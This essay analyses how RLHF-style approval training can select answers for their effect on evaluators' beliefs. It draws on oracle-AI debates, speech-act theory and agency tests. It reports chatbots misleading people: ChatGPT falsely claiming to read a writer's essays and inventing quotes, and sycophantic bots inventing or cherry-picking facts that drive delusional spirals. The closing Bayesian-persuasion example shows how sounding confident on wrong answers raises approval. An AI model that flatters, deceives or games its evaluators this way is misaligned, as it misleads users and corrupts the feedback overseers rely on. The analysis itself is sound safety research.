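# The evaluator's mind as the environment a question-answering AI acts upon

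## The argument and the terms it uses

A question-answering system, called an "oracle" in older literature, is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. One argument in AI safety holds that such a system acts on its readers' minds, though people often think of it as passive because it moves no machinery and spends no money. Each answer affects the mind of the person who reads it, and developers commonly train these systems on readers' judgments of the answers. According to the argument, training therefore favors answers that leave readers in an approving state of mind, and the reader's mind is the system's environment, as a maze or a game board is for other learning systems.

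### One question and two answers

A person asks two language models, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes this example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many models. A developer who trains a model on these judgements makes it more likely to give answers like GPT-4's.

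The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, introduces them with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The room is the environment, which receives the action, changes state, and so determines the reward.

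Most of this carries over easily to the South African question, though the room is harder to match. The action is the whole answer. The policy is the language model, which maps each question to a distribution over possible answers. The reward comes from the person's preference. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, nothing corresponds to the room. The state is just the question, which the developer draws from a dataset, and the answer has no influence on which question comes next. One question and one answer make a complete episode. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses "environment" more broadly, to mean any external evaluator of a language model, most often a second model that imitates human ratings. The two accounts are compatible, since an evaluator can return a score even if no change in the evaluator is represented in the mathematics.

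The argument is about that unrecorded change. The person's belief state, meaning the probabilities they assign to the relevant possibilities at a given moment, may have changed between reading the answers and choosing one. Suppose the person began with even odds on Zuma and Ramaphosa, and after reading put 90% on Ramaphosa, partly because the second answer sounded careful. Their choice would then reflect a belief that the answers helped to produce. If the person already knew that Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018, neither answer would shift that belief, and they would judge the answers against a fact they knew independently, though the careful tone might still have earned the second answer some extra credit. The survey's example contains only the question, the answers and the preference, so it cannot show which of these happened. The argument is strongest where evaluators cannot check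 the answer for themselves.

### From a preference to a trained model

An evaluator is a reader whose rating helps train or select the system. Approval is that rating, which may be a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Approval training is any training that makes highly rated answers more likely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The classic recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, has three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare answers to the same question, and the developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts ratings. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts in this stage. In the last stage, the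 policy answers another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards those with high scores.

Liu and colleagues give the usual statistical form of the second stage, the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The probability that an evaluator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

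Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that it affected people's choices.

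The last stage then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average predicted rating. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\tau$, that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

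This arrangement complicates the idea of a mind as an environment. When a human rates an answer, the answer changes the human's beliefs, and those beliefs influence the rating. The reward model predicts the rating directly from the question and answer, and it has no beliefs about South Africa for an answer to change. During the last stage, the policy is therefore trained against a fixed summary of how earlier evaluators reacted, so their minds affect it only indirectly. I don't think this refutes the idea, because the summary still reflects any regularities in those reactions, but it makes "the model acts on its evaluator" an imprecise description of much of RLHF.

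A formal model of longer conversations includes the person again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user's current preferences, then train the chatbot over simulated conversations of many turns. The reward model stays fixed, but the user's preferences and cognitive state can change during a conversation, and the chatbot may have to change them to reach the highest-scoring situations. The user's mind is therefore part of the state in the full technical sense, as the temperature was for the thermostat.

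RLHF is only one part of how developers now finish training a language model. Lambert lists it with imitation of example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The argument applies to the part of training that depends on someone's rating or a prediction of that rating.

### The argument in four steps

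With these terms the argument is short.

1. An answer changes the belief state of the person who reads it.
2. When that person is an evaluator, the rating depends on the belief state after reading.
3. Approval training makes highly rated answers more likely.
4. Approval training therefore searches, by way of answers, for belief states from which evaluators give high ratings.

The first step can look trivial, since every sentence does the same to its reader, and philosophers of language have long treated utterances as acts. The argument depends mostly on the second step. The thermostat gets its reward only if the room is near 70°F, whereas an evaluator rewards an answer for how good it seems, judging partly from evidence the answer itself supplied. The evaluator can therefore give a high rating to a good answer they recognise as good, or to a poor one they have come to think is good. In the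 fourth step, "searches" means only trying variations and keeping the ones that score well, as any such procedure does.

The conclusion also does not, by itself, show that approval training is dangerous. If evaluators gave high ratings only after coming to believe something true, a search over their belief states would be a search for true beliefs, and approval training would resemble good teaching. The fourth step implies a danger only if false or unsupported beliefs sometimes earn ratings as high as true ones do, and training can find the answers that produce those beliefs. Whether this is so depends on the evaluators, the questions and the strength of the training, not on how the terms are defined.

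### Three claims of different strength

People who make this argument may mean any of three claims. The weakest, the effect claim, is that answers change what readers believe. A researcher can test it by recording people's beliefs before and after they read an answer. The researcher doesn't need to know how the system was trained, and a printed leaflet could pass the same test.

The selection claim adds that approval training selects answers according to the change they produce in evaluators. Showing that chatbots persuade people does not establish this, because a system could be persuasive for reasons unrelated to its training signal. To test the claim properly, researchers have to show that ratings follow what evaluators believe even when those beliefs are false, and then that training on those ratings shifts the policy toward those beliefs.

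The planning claim, the strongest, holds that the trained system represents its evaluator and chooses answers to steer that evaluator. Selection alone cannot establish this. When birds eat the most conspicuous moths, the surviving population becomes harder for birds to see without any moth planning it. A language model could likewise acquire habits that please evaluators without representing them. Evidence for planning would have to come from the network's internals, or from experiments that change the evaluator and find the system adapting in ways that training had not already rewarded.

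Refuting the planning claim does not refute the selection claim. Critics of the argument often attack the idea of a scheming oracle, and its defenders sometimes respond with evidence that text is persuasive. Neither the criticism nor the evidence is very relevant to whether approval training favours answers for their effect on evaluators.

### How the debate began

The debate about oracles is older than RLHF for language models. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) was already describing the proposal as one that people kept reinventing. They suggested building a superintelligence that only answers questions, on the theory that it would need no goals.

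Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that finding answers already takes goals of a kind. The system has to plan what to learn, make sense of its data, and pick the right answer out of an enormous space of possible responses, which takes powerful optimisation. *Oracle AI* describes the resulting worry that a system bent on correct answers might seek more computing power and convert everything around it into computers. That danger comes from the system's need for resources and doesn't depend on a reader's approval. It would also apply to a weather forecaster whose builders score it only against measured rainfall. Conversely, approval training can favour flattering answers in a system much too simple to plan its own learning. The two arguments get confused because both find "optimisation" behind an innocent-looking answer, but Yudkowsky means the work of finding an answer,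 while the approval argument means the training that decides which answers survive.

Two other passages in *Dreams of Friendliness* come closer to the approval argument. When an imagined opponent suggests sealing the AI in a box and only letting it talk, Yudkowsky objects that human beings "are not secure systems". The essay also opens by recalling an AI that learns from human smiles and ends up producing smiles by horrible means. Together these passages come near to the approval argument, but the essay does not combine them. The AI that learns from smiles is not an oracle, and nobody trains the essay's oracle on people's reactions.

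One reader commented below the essay, "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." An actuator is the part a control system uses to move something, such as a motor or a valve. The reader was complaining that advice is a weak actuator, because it keeps humans in the loop and so works slowly. Another commenter, Shane, proposed a more passive machine that would only maintain a vast probability distribution for people to consult, and thought the danger lay in what people did with it. Yudkowsky doubted that even this was safe, because if the machine had to model hostile AIs, its contents might tempt or "hack" the human who examined them.

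The first long academic treatment in this line is *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", so answering is a way of acting under their definition. *Oracle AI* reports that they discuss psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit through social engineering. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They are concerned with a superintelligence whose motives may be flawed, so the manipulation they fear belongs under the planning claim.

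A plainer version came from the study of commercial software. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) wrote that the environments of systems such as video recommenders "are human minds". In their model, which does not require superintelligence, the system takes an action, the state of its environment changes with some probability, and the payoff depends on what the user then does, such as clicking. But their formal model limits the environment to the user's observable actions, and they treat changes of belief as a second-order effect. In the approval argument, the change of belief comes before the reward and helps determine it.

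The most direct recent statement of the argument is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They write that methods like RLHF "explicitly reward outputs for their downstream effects on evaluator preferences", and that together with the imitation of human text this creates a selection pressure towards outputs that steer the world. They offer this as motivation and do not test it. The word "preferences" can be read in two ways. If it means the choice an evaluator makes between two answers, the statement describes the RLHF recipe accurately. If it means what the evaluator wants from then on, the statement goes beyond the standard recipe, which scores each answer once and does not measure how the evaluator's preferences change afterwards. On either reading, the claim is about which outputs training selects for. It has led to designs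 that remove the reader's reaction from the training signal, including their own Predictor and the older counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it.

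## In what sense an answer is an action

The argument first counts an answer as an action, a word people use in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an action is any output that the environment responds to. When a thermostat switches on a heater, that is an action because the room warms up, regardless of whether the thermostat has intentions. Engineers applied the same idea to messages long before large language models. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes KQML and other languages for communication between programs, in which every message is a type of action, such as informing, requesting or proposing.

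For something to count as an action, philosophers usually require an intention as well. Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm to pump water, poison the people in a house, overthrow a regime, and bring peace. This one movement fits several descriptions, and Herzog asks which of them the man knows about. A hired hand who worked the pump without knowing about the poison would still kill the people in the house, but not intentionally. An answer from a language model also fits several descriptions, as a string of text, a reply to a question, and perhaps the thing that convinced a reader. Philosophers disagree about whether the model intends any of this, but the answer may convince the reader whether or not it does.

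### Saying, doing and bringing about

The philosopher J. L. Austin named three such descriptions of speech in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Kaufmann quotes his wording in *A Plea for Perlocutions*. The locutionary act is producing words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, warning or announcing a verdict. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, the "consequential effects upon the feelings, thoughts or actions" of an audience. Someone who shouts "gas leak" says that gas is escaping, warns the neighbours, and alarms them. The shout would still be a warning if it alarmed nobody, and a visitor who finds a forgotten note about an old leak can be alarmed even though nobody is warning them.

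A conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025 illustrates all three. Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss it in detail in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Guinzburg wanted help choosing essays to show a literary agent, and ChatGPT said it would read and judge them as an editor would. It called the first essay "stunning" without ever retrieving it from her link. When she later asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. The locution was a set of false sentences about reading. The illocution, if there was one, was an assurance. The perlocutionary effect was that Guinzburg kept sharing essays until the answers made her suspicious.

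The approval argument depends only on the perlocutionary effect. If an evaluator believes that a system has read an essay and rates its comments accordingly, the rating is the same whether or not the system gave a genuine assurance. The distinction between act and effect may also explain why oracles seem passive. Austin lists answering a question as an illocutionary act, and an answer described that way is finished as soon as the system has given it, before it affects the reader.

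### Whether a machine can assert or manipulate

On the best-known account of assertion, which Paul Grice published in 1957, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend the belief to arise partly because of that recognition (Williams and Bayne, *Chatting with Bots*, 2024). A speaker with these intentions must be able to think about other minds. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot, because understanding other minds is a form of understanding causes, and the models don't understand causes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing because words have no settled meaning without a speaker's intentions to fix what they refer to.

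Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack such intentions but deny that meaning depends on them. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse then carries out a test, the nurse has followed an instruction that the doctor never meant to give. The example is convincing about meaning, but the approval argument doesn't depend on it, because readers would form beliefs from what a chatbot's sentences seemed to mean even if the sentences meant nothing.

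Other philosophers add a social condition for assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that an asserter produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They allow that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition but think current models fail the second, because losing credibility is not bad for them. Williams and Bayne quote their example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but nothing is at stake for it, so it asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne themselves settle on "proto-assertion", an intermediate status they compare to that of a toddler who, asked about the day, says "zoo!". In practice, the question matters mostly for responsibility. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech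 Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that either chatbots do not speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

Intention matters more for manipulation, since a person who misleads someone by accident has not manipulated them in the ordinary sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking for incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It says a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which requires no inner experience. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) adopt this definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would also let a court consider the intentions of designers or users, or foreseeable effects. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice, so a technology can manipulate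 people without intending anything. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effects by shifts in users' beliefs. A shift in belief cannot establish the steering by itself, because an honest correction shifts beliefs too.

Someone who denies that machines assert or manipulate can therefore accept every step of the approval argument. Stone and Stojnić raise a more relevant doubt, that a reward model might simply score certain words higher. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A sycophantic system answers "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. The "yes" gets approval whatever the reader comes to believe. A pleasant word still acts on the reader, but it affects mood more than belief, so an argument about belief states does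 not automatically cover it.

### The triviality objection

Once the argument drops intention, it seems to cover far too much. If having effects were enough to make something an agent, every object would be one. A parent reads 39.5°C on a thermometer, decides that the child is seriously ill, and drives to a hospital. A walker looks at a map and turns back before dark. A shopkeeper uses a calculator and learns that last month made a loss. These people may change their beliefs and plans more than most people do after talking to a chatbot. Physical effects are even more common. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky points out that a spinning hard drive moves things outside the room by neutron diameters, and that chaotic physics can magnify such a small disturbance.

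Philosophers of assertion face the same difficulty. Williams and Bayne note that one theory, on which machines assert things on behalf of people, implies that talking clocks and thermometers do too. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and, according to Williams and Bayne, sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. They reply that chatbots can defend, explain and retract what they have said. That may help show that chatbots assert things, but it doesn't show that their answers are actions, because an instrument could do all of this too.

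The objector can add that approval also selects ordinary instruments. Shops stop stocking thermometers that customers return, and mapmakers respond to complaints. The second and third steps of the argument then seem to hold for a thermometer, yet hardly anyone would conclude that its manufacturer is searching over customers' minds. On this view, the argument either implies that every source of information is an agent or shows nothing specific to oracles.

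But an effect becomes a target only when something chooses the outputs because of that effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Likewise, the thermometer would have read 39.5 whether or not that figure frightened parents.

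Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer clarifies the case of the shops. If recalibrating means checking the thermometer against melting ice, button presses influence when it is corrected but not what it reads afterwards. If recalibrating means shifting the scale until the presses stop, the readings would drift toward whatever people already believed about the temperature, which would be approval training in miniature. Customers' approval can work in either way, depending on what the maker checks the readings against. The argument therefore extends beyond AI, as the objection claims, but not to every source of information.

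### The test in *Discovering Agents*

Kenton and colleagues turn the reply into a definition. They count a system as an agent if its policy would change to suit a change in what its actions bring about. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and on the icy floor it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p=0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

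$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that $p=0.25$, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. A rock on the same ice would do nothing new. The change has to last over many trials, because a mouse cannot adapt to a single slip that it had no way of expecting.

Suppose a bold answer convinces an evaluator with probability $p$ and a hedged one with probability $1-p$, and that evaluators approve with probability $q$ when convinced and $1-q$ when not. With the values of $p$ and $q$ from the mouse example, evaluators approve bold answers 70% of the time and hedged answers 30%, so training on approval favours boldness. If evaluators become wary of boldness and $p$ falls to 0.25, training favours hedging.

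The definition also distinguishes a target from a means. In this example, approval is the target and conviction is only a means to it. If $q=0.5$, approval no longer depends on whether the reader is convinced, so both kinds of answer win approval half the time and training does not favor the more convincing kind. If $p=0.5$, bold and hedged answers convince readers equally often, so again neither has an advantage. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the similar point that a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them.

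The test's result depends on which variables a researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues show that when a model omits the real target, their procedure labels whatever leads directly to it as the target. A study that recorded evaluators' beliefs but not their ratings could therefore report belief as the target of training.

### Four systems under the test

An ordinary thermometer fails the test because its readings stay the same however people react to them. The result can change if the test also covers the people who made the device. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

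Suppose developers train a language model only to predict recorded text. They fix the text in advance, and training scores each guess against the word that actually came next. If the model's future readers became easier to convince, the scores would be the same, and so would the trained model. The training process adapts to how it is scored, so it is an agent of a kind, but its target is accurate prediction.

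The model does depend indirectly on human readers, because people wrote the recorded text, often to convince other people. If those readers had been different, the text would have been different, and so would the model. *Discovering Agents* handles this with a second check, which counts an adaptation as aimed at an effect only if the adaptation disappears once the output can no longer have that effect. The predictor fails this check because it would follow the altered text even if nobody ever read its output. It may be very persuasive, having learned from persuasive writers, but its training did not select its outputs for their effect on its own readers. That would change if the developers trained several predictors and released the one that users liked best.

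A model in approval training gives a different result, because if evaluators found different answers convincing, they would give different ratings, and training would produce a different policy. This can hold even when the ratings come from a reward model, which has no beliefs to change. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar case, a recommender system rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Earlier researchers had concluded that the system had no incentive to influence the user's opinions, but Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If developers fitted it to past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and through them the recommendations. A reward model fitted to evaluators' choices transmits their reactions in the same way. However, if evaluators change after the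 developers have fixed the reward model, the policy won't respond until someone collects new ratings.

Kenton and colleagues analyze these cases theoretically, and their proofs assume a system that always finds its best policy. Researchers could run the test on a language model by training two copies with evaluators who find different things convincing, then comparing the copies' answers. If the answers matched, that might mean only that the training was too weak to make them differ. How strongly training responds to such differences is a question for the mathematics of selection.

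Finally, suppose the developers freeze the weights of the approval-trained model and release it. If readers then start to distrust bold answers, the model will keep giving them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, though the training process that produced it is. The selection claim requires only the training process to be an agent, but the planning claim requires the trained model itself to be one.

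A frozen language model may still pass the test, though a frozen thermostat could not. Kenton and colleagues observe that people are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A user can do the same with a chatbot by writing in the prompt that the person grading its answers distrusts confidence. If the answers become more hedged, the model has adapted without any change to its weights, but it may only be following a hint about style. To help distinguish the two, the user can describe the same person's tastes in a second prompt but add that someone else will do the grading. If the model still hedged, it would look like it was following the hint. If it stopped, that would be some evidence that it had been aiming at the grade.

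## How a reader's beliefs respond to a chosen answer

If bold answers win approval by convincing people, their success depends on how readers revise their beliefs. The standard rule for doing this well is Bayes' rule. For a reader weighing a hypothesis $H$ against its opposite, it is

$$\frac{P(H\mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{not }H\mid \text{answer})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid H)}{P(\text{answer}\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

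The first fraction on the right is the reader's prior belief, written as odds. The second compares how likely this answer was if $H$ is true with how likely it was if $H$ is false. To work out the second fraction, the reader needs both the words of the answer and an assumption about how the speaker chose them.

Suppose a patient thinks an operation is 50% likely to be safe and asks the surgeon about it, who describes a former patient who recovered well. Say that 80% of patients recover well if the operation is safe and 40% if it isn't. If the surgeon picked the case at random, the patient was twice as likely to hear about a good recovery if the operation is safe, and should move from 50% to 67%. If the surgeon only ever mentions good recoveries, the patient was equally likely to hear about one either way, and should stay at 50%. A patient who mistakes a hand-picked case for a random one ends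 up too confident that the operation is safe, even though the story is true and the arithmetic is correct.

People's assumptions about a source affect how much it persuades them, though not always in the way Bayes' rule would suggest. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which made arguing seem pointless. That assumption has little to do with whether the AI's replies were selective.

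### A chatbot that validates its reader

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) open *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* with his case and ask whether such a spiral requires a careless reader. They simulate conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian reader.

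Their running example is whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round has four steps.

1. The reader voices an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. A reader who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time, and otherwise voices a doubt.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts that bear on the question, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
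3. The bot reports one of the facts, perhaps falsely.
4. The reader updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the third step the bot follows one of two rules. With probability $1-\pi$ it is impartial, and reports one of the facts truthfully and at random. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic, and sends the message

$$\rho^*=\arg\max_{\rho}\;P_{\text{reader}}\big(H=H^*\mid\rho\big),$$

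where $H^*$ is the opinion that the reader has just voiced. In words, it picks whichever message would most raise the reader's confidence in that opinion. Suppose the reader voices a doubt, and the headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. The impartial rule reports either one. The sycophantic rule reports the allergic reaction, or else claims that the study did find a link.

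The sycophantic rule selects messages by their effect on a belief state, as approval training does according to the selection claim. But Chandra and colleagues write the rule into their model by hand, so they examine the consequences of such a rule without showing that training produces one.

Chandra and colleagues begin with a naive reader, who assumes that the bot is always impartial. This reader believes that a claim pointing towards danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each such claim multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. One claim moves the reader from 50% to 60%, and a second moves them to 69%. A claim pointing the other way undoes one of these steps, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when the reader becomes at least 99% sure of the false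 view within 100 rounds. A net eleven claims towards danger fall just short of that threshold, with odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and a net twelve pass it, with odds of about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

The sycophantic bot supports whatever view the reader voices, so if the reader doubts vaccines in one round and defends them in the next, it supports the doubt and then the defence. Repetition causes the spiral. After one confirming claim, the reader holds the view with 60% confidence and so voices it 60% of the time, which makes another confirmation more likely than a reversal. Unlike an anti-vaccine propagandist, who would push every reader the same way, the bot pushes some towards the truth and others away from it, depending largely on what they happened to say early on.

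### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, from $\pi=0$ to $\pi=1$ in steps of 0.1. An impartial bot almost never caused a spiral. On average, three of its facts support the truth for every two that mislead, so the chance that misleading facts ever outnumber truthful ones by twelve is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts.

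When the bot could invent facts, spirals became more common as $\pi$ rose, and they were significantly more common than the baseline even when only a tenth of the messages were sycophantic. At $\pi=1$, half of all conversations ended in a spiral, because the bot's messages then carried no information about vaccines and the reader was as likely to end up certain of one view as of the other. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the reader had said. It misled readers too, but less often at every $\pi$ above zero, which suggests that tailoring false facts to the reader added to the harm.

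Limiting the bot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. The model's own numbers explain why. An impartial bot reports a misleading fact in 40% of rounds. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot, whose reader has just voiced the false view, needs only one of its two facts to be misleading, and the chance of that is $1-0.6^2=64\%$. If the reader has voiced the true view, the bot reports a misleading fact only when it has nothing else, which happens 16% of the time. For a reader who puts probability $b$ on the false view, the next fact is therefore misleading with probability

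$$0.64\,b+0.16\,(1-b)=0.16+0.48\,b.$$

This passes one half when $b$ reaches about 71%. A naive reader is past that point after seeing three more misleading facts than accurate ones, and from then on a series of true statements tends to move them further from the truth.

An experiment with people also found that requiring accuracy helps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a language model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie substantially raised or lowered belief in the theory, depending on which side they argued. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. Unlike the bot in the simulations, these models had a definite belief to instil, and a conspiracy theory may have fewer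 true facts in its favour than either answer to a question on which the evidence splits three to two.

Real spirals also involve validation that the simulations leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined participants' conversations and found that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Telling someone that their idea is worth billions may make them less willing to doubt themselves, even though it isn't a fact about vaccines or anything else they asked about. The logs come from people who had spiralled, so we can't tell from them how common this is in ordinary use.

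### The reader who knows the incentive

One objection is that people can learn that chatbots flatter. A rational reader who knew this would discount the flattery, as the patient would discount a hand-picked recovery, and so would not be misled.

Chandra and colleagues test the objection with a reader who knows how the sycophantic rule works but not how often the bot uses it. This reader starts with every value of $\pi$ equally likely, then learns about the bot and about vaccines together. The effect of discounting is easier to see with a reader who knows that exactly half the messages are sycophantic and that the bot may invent facts. When this reader voices a doubt about vaccines, the bot agrees with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ if vaccines are dangerous and $0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.7$ if they are safe. Agreement therefore raises the odds that vaccines are dangerous by a factor of only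 8/7, which moves the reader from 50% to 53%, instead of the 60% that would follow if the bot were known to be impartial. Disagreement shifts the reader's belief as much as it would coming from an impartial bot, because only an impartial message would disagree.

In the simulations, informed readers spiralled much less often than naive ones at every level of sycophancy, $\pi$. But when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often with a bot that could invent facts than with an impartial bot. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards, since a bot that agrees with nearly everything is easy to recognise. A bot limited to true facts was harder to detect. Informed readers spiralled more often with it than with the bot that could invent facts, and the rate kept rising with $\pi$.

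The remaining effect has to be small. A reader with a correct model of the bot is calibrated, so when they become 99% sure of something, they are wrong at most about 1% of the time. If they start at even odds, at most about 1% of conversations can therefore end in a spiral, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The objection is therefore mostly right about the informed reader in this model. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

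Real people do not have a correct model of the bot, and a warning gives them only part of one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to shift their political views. Some first read a short notice that such models may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Without the notice, views moved about 8 points on average on a 100-point scale. The notice cut this movement by 48%. A version that also disclosed which side the model would argue for worked no better than the general notice.

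Some of what remained may have been reasonable, since an argument can be good even if the speaker has a motive for making it. The experiments may also understate the difficulty with sycophancy, because the model usually argued against what participants thought, and people may discount a challenge more easily than a compliment. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiralling.

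### Winning approval from a fully informed reader

Economists had already found that a persuader can benefit even when the audience knows everything about the persuader's strategy. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the result of the investigation honestly but can choose what to investigate, and choosing well gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

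The same numbers work for a question-answering system. Suppose 30% of its answers are right, the reader cannot check them, and the reader approves an answer when they are at least 50% confident that it is right. The system can sound confident or hedge. It always sounds confident when it is right, and does so for a fraction $x$ of its wrong answers. A reader who knows this policy and hears a confident answer concludes that

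$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{confident})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}.$$

This is at least 0.5 as long as $x$ is no more than 3/7. At 3/7, 30% of the system's answers are confident and right, and another $0.7\times3/7=30\%$ are confident and wrong. The reader approves all of them, so the system wins approval 60% of the time. If it sounded confident only when right, it would win approval 30% of the time. If its tone were unrelated to whether it was right, the reader would stay at 30% confidence and never approve.

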